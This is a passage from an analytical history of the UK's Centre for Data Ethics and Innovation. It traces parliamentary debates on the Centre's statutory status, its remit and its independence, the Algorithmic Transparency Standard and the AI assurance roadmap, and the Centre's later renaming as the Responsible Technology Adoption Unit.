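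That proposal led to the Algorithmic Transparency Standard, which the Cabinet Office developed with the Centre and published in November 2021. It is the closest thing to a national standard that the Centre helped to make. The standard is a template in which a public body describes an algorithmic tool's purpose, the data it uses, how it affects decisions and who is responsible for it. In February 2024 ministers announced that government departments would have to use the standard.

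The standard is practical and national, and it now has some force, so it meets part of the request for a framework on the *use* of AI. But it does not apply to businesses, and it governs disclosure more than conduct, so a department could use an unfair system and still comply in full by describing it accurately.

The Centre's roadmap for AI assurance followed in December 2021 and developed what Taylor had told the Lords. It described how a market might grow for services that audit, test and certify AI systems. Of the three, the roadmap came closest to the oversight that the AI Committee had wanted in 2018, but with many private assessors instead of one public body and its seal. Assessors would need standards to check systems against, and the roadmap left most of those for others to write.

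Much of that work went to the AI Standards Hub, a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the British Standards Institution and the National Physical Laboratory. The hub came out of the government's 2021 national AI strategy, according to evidence published by UK Parliament. In May 2022 Lord Clement-Jones was looking to the hub and the Turing Institute, rather than the Centre, to carry the work forward "at pace" (Parallel Parliament, *AI in the UK (Liaison Committee Report)*, 2022).

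### The position in 2026

The UK still has neither the AI code nor the two national frameworks. In 2023 the government set out five cross-sector principles, covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to contest decisions. They overlap most with the AI Committee's second principle. But ministers addressed them to existing regulators, who had no legal duty to apply them, and gave companies no code to sign.

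Putting ethics into practice remained difficult inside government too. The 2021 strategy aimed to make the public sector an exemplar of safe and ethical AI. The National Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) found that many bodies shared the work without clear accountabilities, an implementation plan or measures of progress.

Opening a Lords debate on 4 June 2026, Lord Holmes, another former member of the AI Committee, called for an end to the "voluntary, partial, piecemeal approach" and for a cross-sector AI bill "now", according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026). In 2018 he and his colleagues had thought that AI-specific regulation was not yet appropriate, and had proposed the code as a possible basis for later regulation.

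## Adviser or regulator: the Centre's legal status, remit and independence

Ministers said they did not want a regulator, and the power to withdraw a seal of approval would have made the Centre close to one. Matt Hancock told the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence that the Centre "will not be a regulatory body" but would provide leadership on how people use AI. He wanted it to have ethicists as well as technical experts, so that it would consider what people should do with the technology as well as what they could do. He cited the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) as an example of this approach.

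This choice was puzzling because the HFEA is a regulator, which licenses fertility clinics and research on human embryos. Parliament created it through a 1990 Act, after a committee under Baroness Warnock studied in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and the moral questions it raised. In written evidence to the AI Committee, Baroness Harding credited the Warnock committee with settling public opinion and setting the framework for balanced regulation, so that the country could benefit from the technology.

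Hancock's description of the Centre fits the Warnock committee much better than it fits the HFEA. Warnock and her colleagues debated the ethics and gave advice, and Parliament then passed a law and created a separate body to apply it. But the government had said in its advertisement for a chair that it would put the Centre on a statutory footing. Considering this plan alongside Hancock's description, the AI Committee concluded in paragraph 358 that the Centre would not be very different from a regulator. It warned that "Care must be taken to not do this inadvertently", and added that the plans could serve as a "possible blueprint for a regulator if, and when, one is necessary".

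The comparison with the HFEA justified this worry more than the promise of a statute did, because an Act of Parliament can create a body that only gives advice. Establishing a body by statute mainly determines who can abolish it or change its purpose. Whether the body has any powers is a separate choice.

### Why the committee did not want an AI regulator

The committee's witnesses disagreed about whether AI needed new law. The trade association techUK and the Law Society thought existing law was enough, at least for now. The law firm Baker McKenzie preferred to begin with ethical frameworks and regulate in stages. The Foundation for Responsible Robotics wanted immediate action because nobody could guarantee that algorithms were unbiased. Another law firm, Bristows, argued that regulation could help companies by increasing public trust, as it had in aviation.

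A few witnesses wanted a dedicated regulator. ORBIT, an organisation that promotes responsible research in computing, argued that AI was changing too quickly for ordinary legislation, so a regulator should oversee the technology, help develop standards and enforce them. Javier Ruiz Diaz of the Open Rights Group replied that a new regulator might overlap with many others, and that it would be better to teach the existing ones about AI. Jerry Fishenden, a visiting professor at the University of Surrey, warned that if the law covered only software described as AI, some suppliers would stop describing their products that way.

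The members sided with the sceptics, noting that few witnesses had a clear idea of what specific regulation to consider. In paragraph 386 they concluded that blanket regulation of AI would be inappropriate "at this stage" and that existing regulators were best placed to judge what their own sectors needed. The Office for AI, with the Centre, would look for gaps in existing regulation. The comparison with fertility treatment also fails here, because fertility clinics are a small and recognisable group, whereas banks, hospitals and employers all use AI and already answer to different regulators.

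BEIS agreed with paragraph 386. It promised a £10 million fund to help regulators with new technologies and a ministerial working group on future regulation, supported by the Office for AI and the Centre. The committee had also recommended asking the National Audit Office whether regulators had enough resources for the extra work. In reply, BEIS cited the same fund and the Centre's £9 million but did not mention the audit office.

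The committee's plan for the Office for AI to co-ordinate the new bodies (paragraph 369) made sense for policy, but it was hard to reconcile with the idea of an independent adviser. The office's staff reported to ministers, and the Centre would have needed the other bodies' agreement to its work programme. An adviser in that position cannot easily choose a subject the government would rather avoid, and the committee did not discuss this problem.

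BEIS's reply to these paragraphs was mostly about the Alan Turing Institute, which agreed that co-ordination was vital. BEIS did not say which member of the Cabinet would be responsible for AI policy, or where people should take AI complaints unrelated to data protection, although the committee had asked for clarity on both.

### The promise of a statute

In its reply to the public consultation on the Centre, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018), the UK government repeated its promise to legislate "at the earliest appropriate opportunity", if it could secure the necessary approvals and parliamentary time. Until then the Centre would be an interim body, which would let ministers test its functions before putting them into law.

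Most respondents supported this plan. They thought that a statute would strengthen the Centre's independence, authority and long-term capacity, but that Parliament should wait until the Centre had done some work. A smaller number feared that a statute would confuse the regulatory system. Respondents disagreed about what powers, if any, the Centre should have. One suggestion was a power to request information, which would have helped in a study of recruitment software, for example, because companies might not volunteer the details. Respondents generally agreed that the Centre should not become a regulator, even though most wanted it to be statutory. Careful drafting could therefore probably have avoided the danger that worried the AI Committee.

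The interim Centre had three functions:

- looking for gaps in regulation and governance that could hold back ethical and innovative uses of data and AI;
- agreeing and setting out best practice, codes of conduct and standards;
- advising the government on what action to take.

The second could easily have covered the AI code. But the Centre's chair was accountable to the Secretary of State for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport and had to agree the annual work programme with him. The government had commissioned the first two studies, on bias in algorithms and on how companies use data to shape what people see online. The Centre could give independent advice but had much less freedom to choose its subjects.

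Some respondents from charities and academia doubted that the Centre could be independent enough to challenge unethical practice while staying close to industry, whereas businesses thought the plans put too much emphasis on ethics. The government maintained that ethics and innovation supported each other, but by this point it accepted that the Centre should be "mindful of potential conflicts of interest", particularly over data sharing.

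The government published this reply one day after the Lords debated the 2018 report. Nobody mentioned the statutory footing in that debate, according to the transcript republished by Parallel Parliament (2018). Lord Clement-Jones stressed that his committee had not proposed a new regulator, and asked whether the Centre would have the resources it needed. Lord Janvrin asked who was driving AI policy and how ministers had defined the remits of the various bodies. Lord Stevenson, speaking for Labour, listed five of these bodies and said he could not tell from the government's response "where they all sit".

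Two former members of the committee returned to the fertility comparison. Lord Holmes thought Warnock's work had succeeded because the public was involved and understood who would benefit and what the risks were. Baroness Grender, who had had IVF, was grateful for the combination of an ethical framework and technological progress. Neither asked for the Centre to have the HFEA's powers.

Lord Henley, the minister, said that a core part of the Centre's remit would be to scan existing regulation and advise on gaps. He warned against regulating badly, citing the early law that required a man with a red flag to walk in front of every motor car. Lord Freyberg had already quoted Luciano Floridi, who was about to join the Centre's board, giving a good reply to this kind of argument. Floridi said that people claim both that regulation cannot keep up with technology and that it will destroy innovation,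 but "logically, it can't be both".

Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018) reproduces an exchange from two days after the debate, in which a peer assumed that the Centre would "eventually be statutory" and asked to whom it would be accountable as an independent body. The interim Centre was accountable to the Secretary of State. The government had not yet said what would change once there was a statute.

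### Support for a statute in 2020

Roger Taylor, the Centre's chair, wanted the government to keep its promise of a statutory footing. According to Policy Connect (2020), he highlighted the importance of this on 5 February 2020, when he spoke to the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Data Analytics, an informal group of members from both Houses. The group had proposed that the Centre work with Parliament on a "kite-mark" for AI, similar to the AI Committee's seal.

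The following week the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which is not part of Parliament, went further in its report on AI in the public sector. It recommended giving the Centre a "regulatory assurance role" and an independent statutory footing, according to Legal Futures' *Standards committee backs AI "regulatory assurance body"*. The term suggests a body that checks how well regulation covers AI, rather than one that regulates companies itself. The committee warned that public bodies would undermine the rule of law if they introduced algorithms without a clear legal basis. That is a strong argument for independence, because the Centre would have to tell parts of the government that they were in the wrong.

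### Overlapping remits

By October 2020 another body, the Regulatory Horizons Council, was advising on whether regulation needed to change to suit new technologies. Lord Clement-Jones asked "where it fitted in the firmament". According to the House of Lords' *Artificial Intelligence Committee* (2020), the transcript of Taylor's evidence to the Liaison Committee, he replied that the council covered every industry, from 3D printing to genetic engineering. The Centre dealt only with AI, he said, but besides regulation it was interested in how organisations govern their own systems and in third-party audits. He added that most governance happens inside organisations rather than between them and a regulator.

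Taylor admitted "a very clear overlap" where regulation and AI meet. He was confident that the two bodies could avoid duplicating or contradicting each other's work because they were already talking. That was a fair answer for the time being, but it relied on goodwill. In 2018 ministers had told the Lords that finding gaps in regulation was a core part of the Centre's job, and two years later another body was doing some of the same work. A statute might have settled who did what, but nobody in the session asked Taylor about one and he did not mention it.

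Nobody asked him what had happened to the AI code either. His questioners included the two AI Committee members who had joined the Centre's first board. Baroness Rock asked whether regulation was keeping pace with AI, and the Bishop of Oxford asked about the balance between privacy and the public good. Lord McFall drew attention to the members' declarations of interest at the start, but the transcript does not list those declarations or show whether either member was still on the board.

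Having former members on the board gave the Lords people who knew the Centre well. However, people who had set the Centre's tasks in 2018 then helped to run it and took part in the 2020 follow-up. This may have made the questioning gentler, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the members with no known connection to the Centre did not ask about the code either.

### What the 2020 follow-up asked for

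Lord Clement-Jones introduced the follow-up report in December 2020 with a call for "more and better coordination" that had to "start at the top", according to UK Parliament. The Liaison Committee wanted a Cabinet committee on AI (paragraph 72) that would first commission a five-year strategy. The strategy would consider whether the existing bodies and their remits were sufficient (paragraph 73). The Liaison Committee also said that the Centre should not be afraid to challenge unethical uses of AI by "other governments or organisations" (paragraph 33), but it did not address the harder problem of how the Centre could safely challenge its own government.

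It is unclear whether the Liaison Committee asked for the Centre to be given a statutory basis. Hansard records Lord Clement-Jones telling the Lords in May 2022 that the follow-up report had "urged that it be placed on a statutory footing", but the request is not among the conclusions that the UK Government reprinted in its February 2021 reply. If the committee made the request, it did so in the body of the report, where ministers could easily pass over it. The AI Committee had not recommended a statute in 2018, when the government had already promised one and members were more worried about what it might lead to.

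In its February 2021 reply, the government said twice that it was considering what the Centre's "future functions should be". The three functions it now planned did not include codes of conduct and standards, which were on the 2018 list, or any explicit duty to advise on regulation. The government did not mention a statutory footing for the Centre. It did not commit to a Cabinet committee, saying only that a national AI strategy, which it was still considering, would cover how ministers and departments governed AI.

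### The government drops the promise

The government announced its decision in a written statement to Parliament on 10 September 2021, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2021). Following an internal review and a consultation on the National Data Strategy, the Centre's primary role should be "operationalising" government policy on data and AI. The Centre would work with organisations to test trustworthy ways of governing the technology and to remove barriers to innovation. It was already running pilots in local government, transport, online safety, recruitment and social care.

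The government said the Centre's status as an expert committee was "adequate" for this work, and that it was not planning to put the Centre on a statutory footing "at this time". The Centre would also not have to report to Parliament separately from its department, although respondents to the 2018 consultation had repeatedly asked for this. Parliament would scrutinise the Centre in the same way as the department's other work. A new advisory board, including some members of the old one, would support the Centre. Edwina Dunn, the deputy chair, became interim chair.

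This is consistent but incomplete. A team that carries out ministers' policy does not need protection from ministers, and working closely with departments can produce results, such as the Algorithmic Transparency Standard, which followed two months later. But the government had promised to give an adviser a statutory basis, and it withdrew that promise by changing the adviser's job. It did not explain who would now give independent advice on AI, or why the earlier arguments for independence no longer applied.

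The Centre gave unwelcome advice even without a statutory basis, such as its proposal for a mandatory transparency duty on public bodies. But the lack of a statute left it insecure. Ministers needed only a written statement to change its purpose thoroughly, whereas they would probably have needed Parliament's agreement if that purpose had been written into an Act.

Parliament could still question the Centre's staff. The Commons Science and Technology Committee put 74 questions to Taylor in February 2019, according to the House of Commons' *Work of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2019). In June 2022 a Commons committee called Felicity Burch, the Centre's executive director, as a witness in its inquiry into digital data and privacy. The witness list in the House of Commons' *The Right to Privacy* (2022) places her within the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. In May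 2022 Lord Clement-Jones reminded the Lords of the call for a statute, which the government had ruled out eight months earlier.

### From advisory board to departmental unit

The new board lasted two years, until its members' terms ended in September 2023. In October a peer asked what plans the government had for the Centre. Viscount Camrose, the minister, answered that it would draw on "a broader pool of expertise" from across the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which was now responsible for it. The Centre would continue its work as part of the department, according to Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2023). The department's officials work for ministers, however expert they are, whereas the board had been the Centre's most visible source of outside judgement. Camrose did not mention a replacement for it.

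In early 2024 the Centre became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. The new name drops "ethics", and "adoption" suggests that the unit's purpose is to get organisations to use the technology. In October 2025 an MP asked how the unit's remit and functions differed from the Centre's. Ian Murray, a minister in the department, replied that the remit had not changed with the name, as the previous government had already told Parliament, according to Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2025). This is plausible, because the larger change came in 2021, when the Centre's main job became putting government policy into practice.
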